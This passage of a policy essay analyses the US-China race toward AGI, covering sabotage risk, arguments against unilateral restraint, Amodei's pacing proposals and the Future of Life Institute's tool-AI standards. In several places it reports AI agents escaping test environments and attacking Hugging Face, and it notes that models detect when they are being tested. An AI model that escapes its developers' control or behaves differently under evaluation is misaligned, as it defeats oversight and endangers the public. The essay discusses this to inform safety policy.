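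The same figures imply a 42% chance of serious Chinese sabotage and a 17% chance that America would carry on regardless, which is the outcome most likely to lead to war. These are one analyst's guesses, and most of the sabotage might be in cyberspace, but 17% is high for a project meant to make the country safer.

Rehman and colleagues object that threatening sabotage is itself "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja call it self-defence against a bid for total power, but an American official might describe the project under threat in the same way. Some RAND researchers would prefer to make an attack less tempting. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making the AI industry more resilient.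 Resilience would help a country recover from an attack without having to threaten one. But unless it came with restraint, China might see a more resilient American industry as one it could no longer stop.

### How Rendall and colleagues weigh the risks

Rendall and colleagues compare three dangers of a race without giving probabilities: being overtaken, war and loss of control. They treat being overtaken as a familiar danger of arms races, since at most one country can win and it might not be the United States.

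They are unsure whether a country that feared being overtaken would deliberately attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

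Rendall and colleagues also describe several ways a race could cause an unplanned war. A country falling behind might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody can count AI abilities as they count missiles, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win, and one might not know that the other had already hacked its systems. A race would also make Taiwan more important to both sides, because it makes many of the most advanced chips. A crisis there, with each side misjudging the other's strength, is a more plausible start to a war than a missile strike on a data centre in Texas.

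AI could also make war less likely by helping countries monitor arms agreements and avoid misjudgements. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could stabilize relations between the powers. But any such benefit would have to last through the period when only one side had AGI.

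Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control potentially far worse than the other two dangers, because it could mean human extinction. This ranking ignores how likely each danger is, so it does not show that loss of control should always take priority. But it leads them to recommend, sensibly, that the United States share what it learns about alignment, because no country gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The United States likewise told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

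They also notice that leaders who think superintelligence is fantasy are less likely to guard against losing control of it, but also less likely to start a war to prevent it. This is awkward for the Future of Life Institute, because convincing Beijing that an American AGI would overthrow every government would give Beijing a good reason not to build its own, but also a good reason to attack the American one.

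### A public project, a secret one and a discovered one

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on what China knows. Suppose Chinese leaders consider American domination and nuclear war equally disastrous, and think a missile strike would have a 50% chance of stopping the American project and a 20% chance of starting a nuclear war. They think a cyberattack would have a 30% chance of stopping the project and a 2% chance of starting a nuclear war.

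If the project is public, as the commission's would have been, China can watch the data centres being built, steal some of the research and start its own programme. Its leaders might therefore see only a 20% chance of American domination. A missile strike would raise their total risk of war or domination from 20% to 28%, a 20% risk of war plus an 8% risk that there is no war but the strike fails and America goes on to dominate. A cyberattack would lower the total to about 16%, so China would launch a cyberattack rather than a missile strike.

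A secret project would be safe from attack only as long as it stayed secret, and the government would have to hide a power supply big enough for a city, a huge order of chips and the disappearance of many well-known researchers. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that America was working on a bomb because its physicists had stopped publishing about nuclear fission. If the project did stay secret, very few people could check whether the system was safe or what its owners meant to do with it, so Katzke and Futerman's fear of concentrated power applies most strongly to a secret project.

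The most dangerous project is a secret one that China discovers late. Chinese leaders would not know how close it was to success, and would probably take the secrecy as a sign of hostile intent. Suppose they now see a 60% chance of American domination, and the project's security is too good for a cyberattack to work. A missile strike would cut their total risk from 60% to 44%, so they would have reason to launch one. Under these assumptions, a strike becomes worthwhile once they put the chance of domination above one in three.

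Real leaders might still hesitate to attack. When the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, some of John F. Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb them, but he chose a naval blockade and a deal. A deal over AGI would require the United States to show China enough of the project to calm its fears. That would make war less likely but would also help China catch up, which the project was meant to prevent.

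## The argument that restraint hands the advantage to China

Many people in Washington would refuse any deal over AGI that helped China catch up, and they object to other kinds of American restraint for the same reason. Some think warnings about losing control of AI are overblown. Others, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, take the warnings seriously but still think letting China lead would be worse.

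### The argument

The strongest version has four premises:

1. China will go on developing powerful AI whatever the United States does.
2. The country that leads in AI gains a large and perhaps decisive advantage.
3. Chinese leadership would be worse for freedom than American leadership, and perhaps worse for safety.
4. A lead gives a country time for safety work, which a country that is behind cannot afford.

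Therefore the United States should not slow down alone.

This conclusion is more modest than the slogans that usually go with it. The United States could accept it without starting a crash programme, and could still slow down if China did the same. The fourth premise is also a clever reply to the Future of Life Institute. The institute worries that safety takes time, and if it does, the more careful country needs a lead in order to have that time.

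Anyone who sees little danger of losing control doesn't need that premise, since the first three are enough to justify going as fast as possible. But people who do see the danger need it, because without it they would be advising the United States to hurry towards a disaster.

### Those who see little danger

Donald Trump gave the shortest version of this argument in September 2026, when he answered Amodei's call for a slowdown by posting that whoever wins AI wins. That claim omits the possibility that the winner loses control of what it built. If he is right that America leads China "by a lot", it can slow down a little and still stay ahead.

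In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, an article for the website UnHerd, Leavy (2026) agrees with Trump's slogan and calls slowing down "an act of painful self-sabotage". Leavy sees two ways to win: publish the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, or reach superintelligence first. Leavy argues that Amodei's plan threatens both. The plan relies on inspectors, tests and an owner who can withdraw a faulty model, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once others have downloaded it. China already leads in open models, and Alibaba's Qwen had three billion downloads in six months.

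Leavy is right that such rules are a poor fit for open models. But the two ways of winning conflict, because if America published its best model, China could download it and America would lose its lead. Reaching superintelligence first is also a victory only if the winner can control it, which is the point in dispute.

James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) objected to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. AEI's warning that a unilateral moratorium would help China is a serious objection whether or not people can control AGI, but the call did not ask the United States to stop alone.

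### Those who accept the danger

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for a race in a long 2024 essay that was read in Washington. He wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He acknowledged the problem of control but thought researchers could probably solve it, and he wanted America far enough ahead to use part of its lead for that work.

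Amodei set out the entente strategy that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about AI's potential benefits. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, expand its AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its rivals. It would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, those outside would become isolated, until even the coalition's adversaries were better off accepting its terms than competing. In June 2026 Amodei was still writing about an alliance of democracies that would use supply chains and export controls to wall itself off from autocracies. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* called this "Cold War logic in AI clothing".

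The fullest statement of the argument is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May that describes two possible futures. In the good one, the United States has stopped chip smuggling, closed off Chinese access to chips in foreign data centres, and made it much harder to distil American models. American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead, so China doesn't match a big American advance from 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world runs on American AI, and Beijing has good reason to cooperate on safety.

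In the bad future, the United States has done none of this. Chinese models are only a few months behind, but China adopts them faster, in its army as well as its economy. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres to much of the world, and Chinese hackers have broken into more foreign infrastructure. In model intelligence, which Anthropic considers the most important measure, this future looks very much like 2026.

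Anthropic bases its hopes on the US lead in computing power. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In earlier Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) said that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

### If America slowed down

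If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would certainly keep building AI for commercial reasons. But the argument depends on China continuing at roughly its present speed, which is much less certain.

The best reason to doubt this argument comes from Anthropic, which says Chinese companies stay close to American ones by smuggling American chips, renting others abroad and training on the answers of American models. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to copy. They would probably slow down too, though by less, since they also have good ideas of their own. A critic who accepts Anthropic's account therefore cannot also say that American restraint would make no difference to China's progress.

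The Chinese government might respond as well. It does not seem to be running a crash programme now, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that no country is guaranteed to race whatever happens. Alvin Wang Graylin calls the idea that China would keep going and win "complete BS" in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*.

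The critics can find some support in Beijing's response to the slowdown Amodei proposed in September. China's commerce ministry attacked his essay, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). But in the essay Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, so the ministry's reply is weak evidence of how China would treat an offer without an embargo.

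### What a lead is worth

Supporters of the argument disagree about what the leader would gain. Aschenbrenner expected a decisive advantage. Anthropic thinks the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and expects a continuing contest in which the leader shapes the rules. On this view, a country that fell behind would suffer but could still catch up, so there is less reason to take desperate risks to stay ahead.

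In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what it means to "lead in AI". America might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China has AI in more of its factories, cars and hospitals. A better model is not enough to build drones, which also require minerals, engineers, energy and production lines. Bauschard wants anyone who warns of a Chinese lead to name a particular ability and show that it works outside a benchmark, defeats the other side's countermeasures and will outlast the next model release.

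Anthropic has one example that meets most of this test. Its Mythos Preview model, which it gave to selected partners in April 2026, can find flaws in software and combine them into attacks. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in the whole of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Chinese spies could have used those bugs before anyone fixed them. So a lead of a few months can matter a great deal in hacking, but the advantage would not last because the rival would soon have a similar model.

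A decisive advantage is harder to get. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a ladder of capability levels. Advocates of a race seem to expect that, at some point on the ladder, a lead of one rung would let a country dominate its rival. It may instead take a lead of fifteen rungs, and nobody may ever be that far ahead. Catching up is usually easier than inventing, and a country with slightly worse AI but far more drones might still win a battle. An intelligence explosion could open a wide gap, but it would also make loss of control more likely, and a government that lost control of its AI could not use it to dominate a rival.

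To show how such doubts change the decision, they start from a prisoner's dilemma with invented payoffs and revise it twice.

| Outcome for one country | As advocates of a race see it | After adding the risks of a race | After doubting that the winner would dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

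They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, the one that is better whatever the rival does. This is true only because of a tie in the last column, where a country whose rival holds back gets 3 whether it races or not. If the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is never the worse choice, so a nervous government would still race.

Their case needs more support, and they add that cooperation would bring benefits of its own and that an American race would make a Chinese one more likely. The second claim alone could make holding back the better choice. If an American race made a Chinese race certain, racing would be worth 1 to the United States. Holding back would be worth 3 times the chance that China also held back, which is more than 1 if that chance is above one in three. The payoffs are only meant to rank the outcomes, so one in three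 is not an estimate, but the example shows that the choice depends heavily on whether China would continue regardless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would continue regardless.

### Freedom and safety under Chinese leadership

The third premise is hard to dispute when it comes to freedom. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications. It argues that dictators have always needed many people to carry out repression, and that AI could remove that need.

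The premise does not show how much risk is worth taking to keep China from leading in AI. Restraint adds some chance of a powerful dictatorship, but racing to prevent that adds some chance that nobody controls AI at all. When Aschenbrenner writes about survival, he counts only the risk of dictatorship.

The evidence on safety is mixed. Anthropic reports that only three of the thirteen leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of 2025. When the US testing centre CAISI used a common trick to get around models' safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese companies also often release their models for download, and anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards.

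These tests measure whether a model will help a criminal, not whether it will escape its makers. American companies are responsible for the best-known escapes. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Chinese companies are not necessarily safer, since they have weaker models and might not report such incidents. Still, it is strange that Amodei, in an essay prompted partly by OpenAI's escapes, wrote of alignment risks that American companies "are carefully preventing".

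Bauschard accuses Amodei of a deeper contradiction in fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would obey Beijing. This is a little unfair, because Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk misalignment, and that China could dominate democracies militarily if it avoided misalignment.

### Whether a lead buys time

A country that is ahead can stop to fix a problem without falling behind. Anthropic adds that a close race would make companies release models sooner and governments more reluctant to regulate them, which agrees with much of the institute's case. The weakness of the fourth premise is that a lead gives a country time to fix problems only if it is willing to slow down. In Anthropic's good future, the American lead is 12 to 24 months "and the lead is growing", which means that nobody is using it to slow down.

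Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that much safety research consists of testing whether models are dangerous, and that such tests achieve little if competitive pressure keeps the developer from holding back a model that fails. Developing AI twice as fast also halves the time researchers have to study each generation of models, or to use it for safety research, before the next one replaces it.

Advocates of speed reply that researchers cannot learn to align advanced AI until they have advanced AI to study. This is partly true, but it is a reason to build AI that is advanced enough to study and then slow down. The argument also does not apply to laws, treaties and public debate, which take time however capable the models are.

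A lead also depends on security. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal or copy most of it overnight. AI companies reach about the second or third of five levels in a widely used classification of cybersecurity, and only the fifth would stop a determined effort by a powerful state. A country in this position gains little by racing, since its rival may soon have whatever it builds, and would do better to spend some months on security first.

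Slowing down may not lose developers much time. Parrack says failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. A company working at a steadier pace might have avoided some of these setbacks and ended up no further behind.

### Amodei's change of mind

By September 2026, Amodei had become the most prominent person making this argument to also call for slower progress. Anthropic had already said that the industry should adopt a lawful and verifiable way to pace itself, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies had also signed an open letter about pacing, which both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed.

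In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

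He did not think the institute had been right all along, writing that the idea of a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so using them to study dangerous AI would have been like using bacteria to study human psychology. He called the models of 2026 a "gold mine" by comparison and thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

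This argument has some merit, but governments could also have used a pause in 2023 to set up inspections, improve security at AI companies and begin talks with China, all of which Amodei now wants done quickly.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

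He hopes to keep the American lead even while pacing reduces it. American companies would slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese projects, and export controls would meanwhile widen that lead again. He asked Washington to ban sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. Since American companies would slow down together, none would lose customers to another.

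By that evening the heads of his competitors OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly supported him, according to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, had spoken against slowing down. Some critics objected more to the part about China than to the slowdown. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War and noted that Amodei had told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China".

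The White House did more than Trump's posts had suggested. It drew up an Accord on Super Intelligence that recommended outside evaluators, and it agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed both in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026 with an outline for a law.

The most original part of the outline is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company that developed a significantly better model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day wait. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block the release, internal use or even training of a model whose abilities have outgrown its safeguards. In September he considered limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, but he now prefers limits based on what a model can do.

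The second essay got a cooler response. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative National Review, described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. OpenAI's leaders published their own essay the same day, which called for shared limits on superintelligence but gave the government no role in enforcing them (Parekh, *AI: Pacing 2.0*, 2026).

### What Amodei has conceded

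Tegmark could claim part of this as a victory. In 2024 the entente strategy involved expanding AI quickly, and in 2026 Amodei, its best-known defender, wants a law to slow AI down. He now accepts, as the institute has argued for years, that AI which builds AI could outrun human control, that commercial competition makes this more likely, and that time for safety can be worth more than speed.

Amodei has largely restated the entente strategy on China. He still holds that democracies must lead, that China must go without the best chips, and that negotiations work best from a position of strength. The November essay rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", and the first reason it gives is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei's reply to people who say that China rules out any slowdown.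 Amodei argues that America has other ways to restrain China, such as three export-control bills he supports, and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. This reply answers Trump and Leavy well, and Mowshowitz agrees with it, but it depends on reasonable precautions being enough.

Amodei's remaining disagreement with the institute is mostly about the burden of proof. He believes that it is possible to build AI safely and would carry on cautiously while the evidence is unclear, though he says of Anthropic that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The institute wants nobody to build superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it will be safe.

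His two aims also conflict. A Chinese official who read the essays would see an offer to slow down together while America is ahead and trying to extend its lead, so agreeing would mean accepting second place. Anthropic expects a large lead to make China more willing to talk about safety. It might, but China could also decide that it needed to catch up before it was too late.

### How much time the lead would buy

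Suppose the American lead is six months, the middle of the four-to-eight-month range, and each country makes one month of progress per month at full speed. The United States then halves its speed and spends the extra time on safety until China catches up.

| What China does | How long the US can stay at half speed | Extra time for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at full speed | 12 months | 6 months |
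| Slows to three-quarters speed, because it has less to copy | 24 months | 12 months |
| Also halves its speed | No limit | 6 months for every year |
| Steals a model that cuts the lead to one month, then continues at full speed | 2 months | 1 month |

If China does not slow down, the extra time is always equal to the lead. With a six-month lead, the United States could stop completely for six months or go at half speed for a year. Either way, it would reach each new level of AI six months later than otherwise, and China would have caught up by the end. The United States would then be in the close race that Anthropic considers bad for safety, with more dangerous AI than it had at the start.

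If China and the United States both halve their speed, the United States gains a year for safety every two years and stays ahead. Even a partial Chinese slowdown doubles the time the United States gets. China would slow down without an agreement if its companies depend on American models as much as Anthropic says they do.

The first row may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that the two countries would move equally fast once they were level. Parrack thinks America's real advantage is its computing power, which is about nine times China's. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. It could then stay level at just over half its top speed. The United States could therefore keep pacing after using up its lead, but only if export controls held and China did not pool its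 chips. Three or four such Chinese companies together would have about as much computing power as the American one.

Amodei says that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. To take that time alone without falling behind China, the United States would need a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic hopes for a lead of that size by 2028 if Washington does everything the company asks. The present lead would allow a delay of six months.

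The law Amodei proposes would use up much less time. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic kept up its 14-day wait, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are median results from an uncertain model, but they suggest that the United States could keep its lead under such a law even if China ignored it, and that the law would provide only a small part of the time Amodei thinks is needed for safety.

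Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than any plausible US lead. He therefore thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to reach superintelligence anyway, he thinks the United States should resume research, going as slowly as it could without losing while trying to slow China down.

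## The institute's alternative: controllable tools, national standards and agreement with China

Max Tegmark thinks a country that gave up on AGI could still have nearly all the benefits of AI. His alternative is "tool AI", which he defines in *The Hopium Wars* as AI that people can control and that helps them reach specific goals. He mentions self-driving cars that prevent road deaths, lessons tailored to each pupil, cheaper goods and faster work on clean energy. His best example is an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, whose makers won a Nobel Prize the month the essay came out.

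### The standards strategy

Tegmark's plan works roughly like this:

1. Each country sets legally binding safety standards for AI, as it already does for drugs, aircraft and restaurant food. The standards are stricter for more dangerous products. (Tegmark contrasts hammers with fentanyl.)
2. Companies go "full steam ahead" with every AI tool that meets the standards.
3. AGI waits until its makers can give quantitative safety guarantees. A company that manages this can make a fortune, so all of them have a reason to spend money on control.
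4. American and Chinese regulators compare notes and align their standards, partly because exporters prefer one set of rules to two.
5. The two powers together press other countries to adopt similar standards, so that no company can escape them by moving somewhere with a weak or corrupt government.

Restrictions on AGI can begin without a treaty. Tegmark expects the American and Chinese governments each to impose them out of self-interest, just as the United States began regulating drugs for its own benefit. He thinks both countries would end up far richer than if one of them came to dominate the planet.

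The plan's main attraction is that it would shift the burden of proof to a model's maker. At present, people who think a model is dangerous have to persuade its maker or a politician, whereas under Tegmark's standards the maker would have to persuade a regulator that it is safe, as a drug company does. The standards wouldn't require agreement on when AGI will arrive or how likely it is to escape.

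### Where the comparison with drugs and aircraft fails

Tegmark wants numerical safety standards because regulators already ask for them in other dangerous industries. By his figures, a jet engine has to fail less than once in a million hours. To be 95% sure of this from tests alone, engineers would need about three million hours without a failure. An AI company could collect that many hours in under two weeks by running 10,000 copies of a model at once. But frontier models, unlike engines, can often detect when they are being tested, so three million hours of good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of how a model would behave once it had real power.

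Nuclear regulators cannot rely on tests alone either, because nobody can run a reactor for a million years to see how often it melts down. Engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators. They can do this because they designed the reactor and know how its parts fit together. Nobody designed the billions of numbers inside an AI model, and Aguirre compares making sense of them to trying to read thoughts by looking into a brain. Until researchers can do better, any estimate of the risk from AGI would be largely guesswork. Tegmark also doesn't specify how low the risk must be. A limit of one in a million a year might delay AGI for decades, while a company might soon persuade regulators that it meets a limit of 1%.

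A new drug can't harm the public until people take it, so a ban on selling it is usually enough. But OpenAI's models broke out while the company was still training and testing them. Tegmark therefore adds that the standards for AGI should cover development too, as they do for experiments that could start a pandemic. That makes his plan much more intrusive than drug approval, because inspectors would need to know what companies were doing inside their data centres. It also rules out any equivalent of a clinical trial, in which a few volunteers take a drug before anyone knows whether it is safe.

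The comparison is weakest on national self-interest. If China approves a bad drug, most of the victims are Chinese, and American regulators can keep it out. But an uncontrolled Chinese AGI would harm Americans whatever the American rules were. The United States therefore needs China to have similar standards for the safety of Americans, which is a much stronger reason than convenience for exporters. It may hold back only if it trusts China to do the same, which is the trust dilemma again.

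A better precedent for pressing other countries to join might be the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the United States and the Soviet Union both promoted. Aguirre makes a similar comparison when he argues that controlling AI in the long run will take international agreements based on shared interests. The treaty has worked fairly well, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have all built nuclear weapons since the 1960s. Exceptions to an AGI agreement could be more dangerous, because the world might not survive even one uncontrolled AGI.

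### A sharper definition

Tegmark's definition of a tool is hard to apply because a regulator would first have to determine whether people could control the system, and nobody knows how to do that for the most advanced systems.

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* gives the regulator more detail. It describes AGI as a combination of three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task and adapting to new ones) and intelligence (being good at them). Full AGI would match or exceed the best people in all three. A system with only one or two of these properties can be very useful without being able to replace people entirely. Aguirre would still require the makers of such a system to keep it controllable, with better controls for more capable tools.

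He would make developers strictly liable for harm if their systems combined all three properties, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Makers of more limited systems would get some protection from this liability. He would also cap the computing power that companies use to train a model and to run it, which would limit how fast a system could work and how capable it could become. Since only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, he thinks governments could enforce the caps.

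The table applies both definitions to three kinds of system.

| System | Tegmark's definition | Aguirre's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | A tool | A tool: brilliant in one narrow field, with almost no autonomy |
| Coding agent that works for a day unaided | Unclear: it has a specific goal, but people do not always keep control | Close to AGI: high autonomy, with considerable generality and intelligence |
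| Military planning system | A tool if officers really control it | Depends on its autonomy, which depends on how the army uses it |

The protein predictor is easy to classify as a controllable tool. A biologist gives it a sequence of amino acids, and it predicts a shape and stops. It is not going to escape human control, though it may need rules against misuse because somebody might use it to help design a toxin.

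The coding agent is much more important to the AI industry. Aguirre noted in his March 2025 essay that autonomy still lagged behind the other two properties. An agent that can do a day's work without help has closed much of that gap. Its language model can usually draft a contract or explain a disease too, so the agent is more general than its job suggests. OpenAI's agents have also escaped from test environments, so it is difficult to describe all such agents as controllable.

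If the agent is not a tool, Tegmark's strategy excludes one of the industry's most valuable products, and giving up AGI means giving up more than he suggests. If it is a tool, companies can use it to build AGI, because it can write and test the code for better AI. In September 2026 the institute proposed a limit on recursive self-improvement, which would deal with this by restricting what companies do with such agents. A company might also assemble parts that had each passed as tools into the kind of hybrid AGI that Tegmark expects, so regulators would need to assess the combination.

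Tegmark counts today's military AI as tool AI "because military leadership does not want to lose control of its technology". But OpenAI did not want to lose control of its models either, so this motive does not distinguish tool AI from other AI. Aguirre's definition is more helpful here because it considers a system's autonomy. A system that suggests three ways to defend a port and leaves the choice to a general has little autonomy. If the general starts approving every suggestion because there is no time to check, the system has far more autonomy, even though its software is the same. A safety standard would therefore have to cover how the army used the system, which armies are reluctant to discuss with inspectors.

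Whether tools offer most of the benefits of AGI therefore depends on which systems regulators count as tools. If they include closely supervised agents, the claim is plausible for medicine, education and much of science, where an expert can check the results. It is much less plausible for automating human labour, the benefit companies want most. Aguirre writes that they hope to capture a large share of the world's $100 trillion of annual output this way. A tool that needs a person to direct it cannot fully replace that person, which the institute considers an advantage but investors may not.

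### Whether a country limited to tools would be secure

If its rival also had only tools, such a country would be about as secure as it is now. It would keep its nuclear weapons, and it could use AI in its drones, factories and intelligence agencies. It could also compete without AGI by putting AI to use throughout its economy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a forum in the US Capitol in September 2025 where panellists suggested that competition with China might depend more on this kind of adoption than on who first built the most advanced model. They thought China could gain a lot from cheap systems that were merely good enough.

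Hacking is a harder problem, because an attacker whose agents work through the night has a great advantage if a person has to approve every defensive step. Aguirre's definition allows a system to be both autonomous and highly intelligent as long as it is narrow, so a program that detected intruders and cut off the affected server by itself could qualify as a tool. Some warships already have guns that shoot down missiles automatically. But Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which helped fix many bugs in the Firefox browser, was a general-purpose model, and a country with only narrow tools might not have found those bugs before its enemies did.

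The greatest danger is a rival that builds AGI and keeps control of it, which Tegmark considers very unlikely. Someone less confident could still favour a tools-only policy, but would want the United States to keep enough chips and power stations to change course.

### What the institute asked of the White House

The institute had a chance to promote these ideas in March 2025, when the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (Van Beek, 2025) set out the institute's requests. Van Beek, its chief government affairs officer, had spent 20 years advising John Thune, by then the Senate Republican leader.

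Besides a moratorium on AI that might escape control, the institute asked for:

- an off-switch on every advanced AI system, which would stop the system automatically if it behaved dangerously and which only a person could reset
- a ban on models that could persuade or manipulate people with superhuman skill
- tougher enforcement of competition law, so that a few large companies did not control AI
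- a programme to protect and reward whistleblowers in the AI industry
- state-by-state reports on how many jobs AI was replacing.

It also proposed export controls on the most dangerous advanced models, which it called RESTRICT models. An expert body such as NIST, the federal standards agency, would decide which models to include. It would assess whether a model could enable catastrophic cyberattacks or help terrorists make biological weapons, and would consider threat assessments from the intelligence agencies. Companies could not avoid the controls by publishing a model openly. Large clusters of the chips that run these models would need a licence that authorised servers regularly renewed. The chips would shut down if the renewals stopped or if they left an approved area.

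Most of these policies are consistent with the institute's opposition to a race. A sensible safety standard would keep a model that could help make a biological weapon off the open internet regardless of competition with China, and the controls do not require American companies to build faster.

The language is harder to defend. Van Beek wrote that leading in frontier models would let the United States promote human flourishing "while maintaining global dominance", and called responsible development a "strategic advantage" in "the global race for AI supremacy". Five months earlier, Tegmark had argued that dominance was worth much less to either country than prosperity for both.

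Van Beek was presumably choosing words that would appeal to the Trump administration. Lobbyists often do this, and a moratorium would need support from people who do not share Tegmark's reasons for it. But a Chinese official who read the submission would see opponents of the race advising the US on how to win it, and might reasonably doubt their offers of cooperation. The wording also does not seem to have persuaded the White House, which published *Winning the Race* four months later.

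### The forum at the Capitol

The institute found a more receptive audience two months later at the Capitol forum, which it held with the Federation of American Scientists. Veterans of the original Manhattan Project helped found the federation. About 80 people took part in the forum, including the Democratic congressmen Bill Foster and Ted Lieu and experts from RAND and the Carnegie Endowment. The federation published its report in January 2026 without attributing remarks to speakers.

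Participants were repeatedly sceptical of a "Manhattan Project for AI". They thought a state-led attempt to build AGI would be infeasible and might backfire, because AI research is largely open, international and private. They also cautioned against assuming that China and the United States were running the same race. Several argued that the pressure came mainly from competition between companies, and that governments were reacting to it.

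This supports the institute's case against the commission, but less strongly than an independent meeting would. The institute helped organise the forum and paid for the report, and the federation did not record how many people held each view. Participants also saw the best models of the time as mostly tools that needed human direction, which is less true of the agents of late 2026.

The report's policy options are much milder than the institute's. They include government tests of advanced models, war games about AI that escapes control, better ways for companies to report incidents, and a central office modelled on the National Counterterrorism Center. None would stop a company from building AGI, and the option on international cooperation concerns allies, not China. The most useful idea for the standards strategy is to define dangerous AI by what it can do, such as automating much of research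 or working alone for long periods. Regulators could test for these abilities without first agreeing on what AGI is.

### The case for talking to Beijing

The institute was already arguing for cooperation with China before the commission's report. In *Panda vs. Eagle*, Brakel (2024), the institute's policy director, answered Leopold Aschenbrenner's call for a race by saying that a race made sense only if somebody could win. Brakel accepted that seeking cooperation would be foolish if China was going to race ahead regardless, and so looked at what influential people there were arguing.

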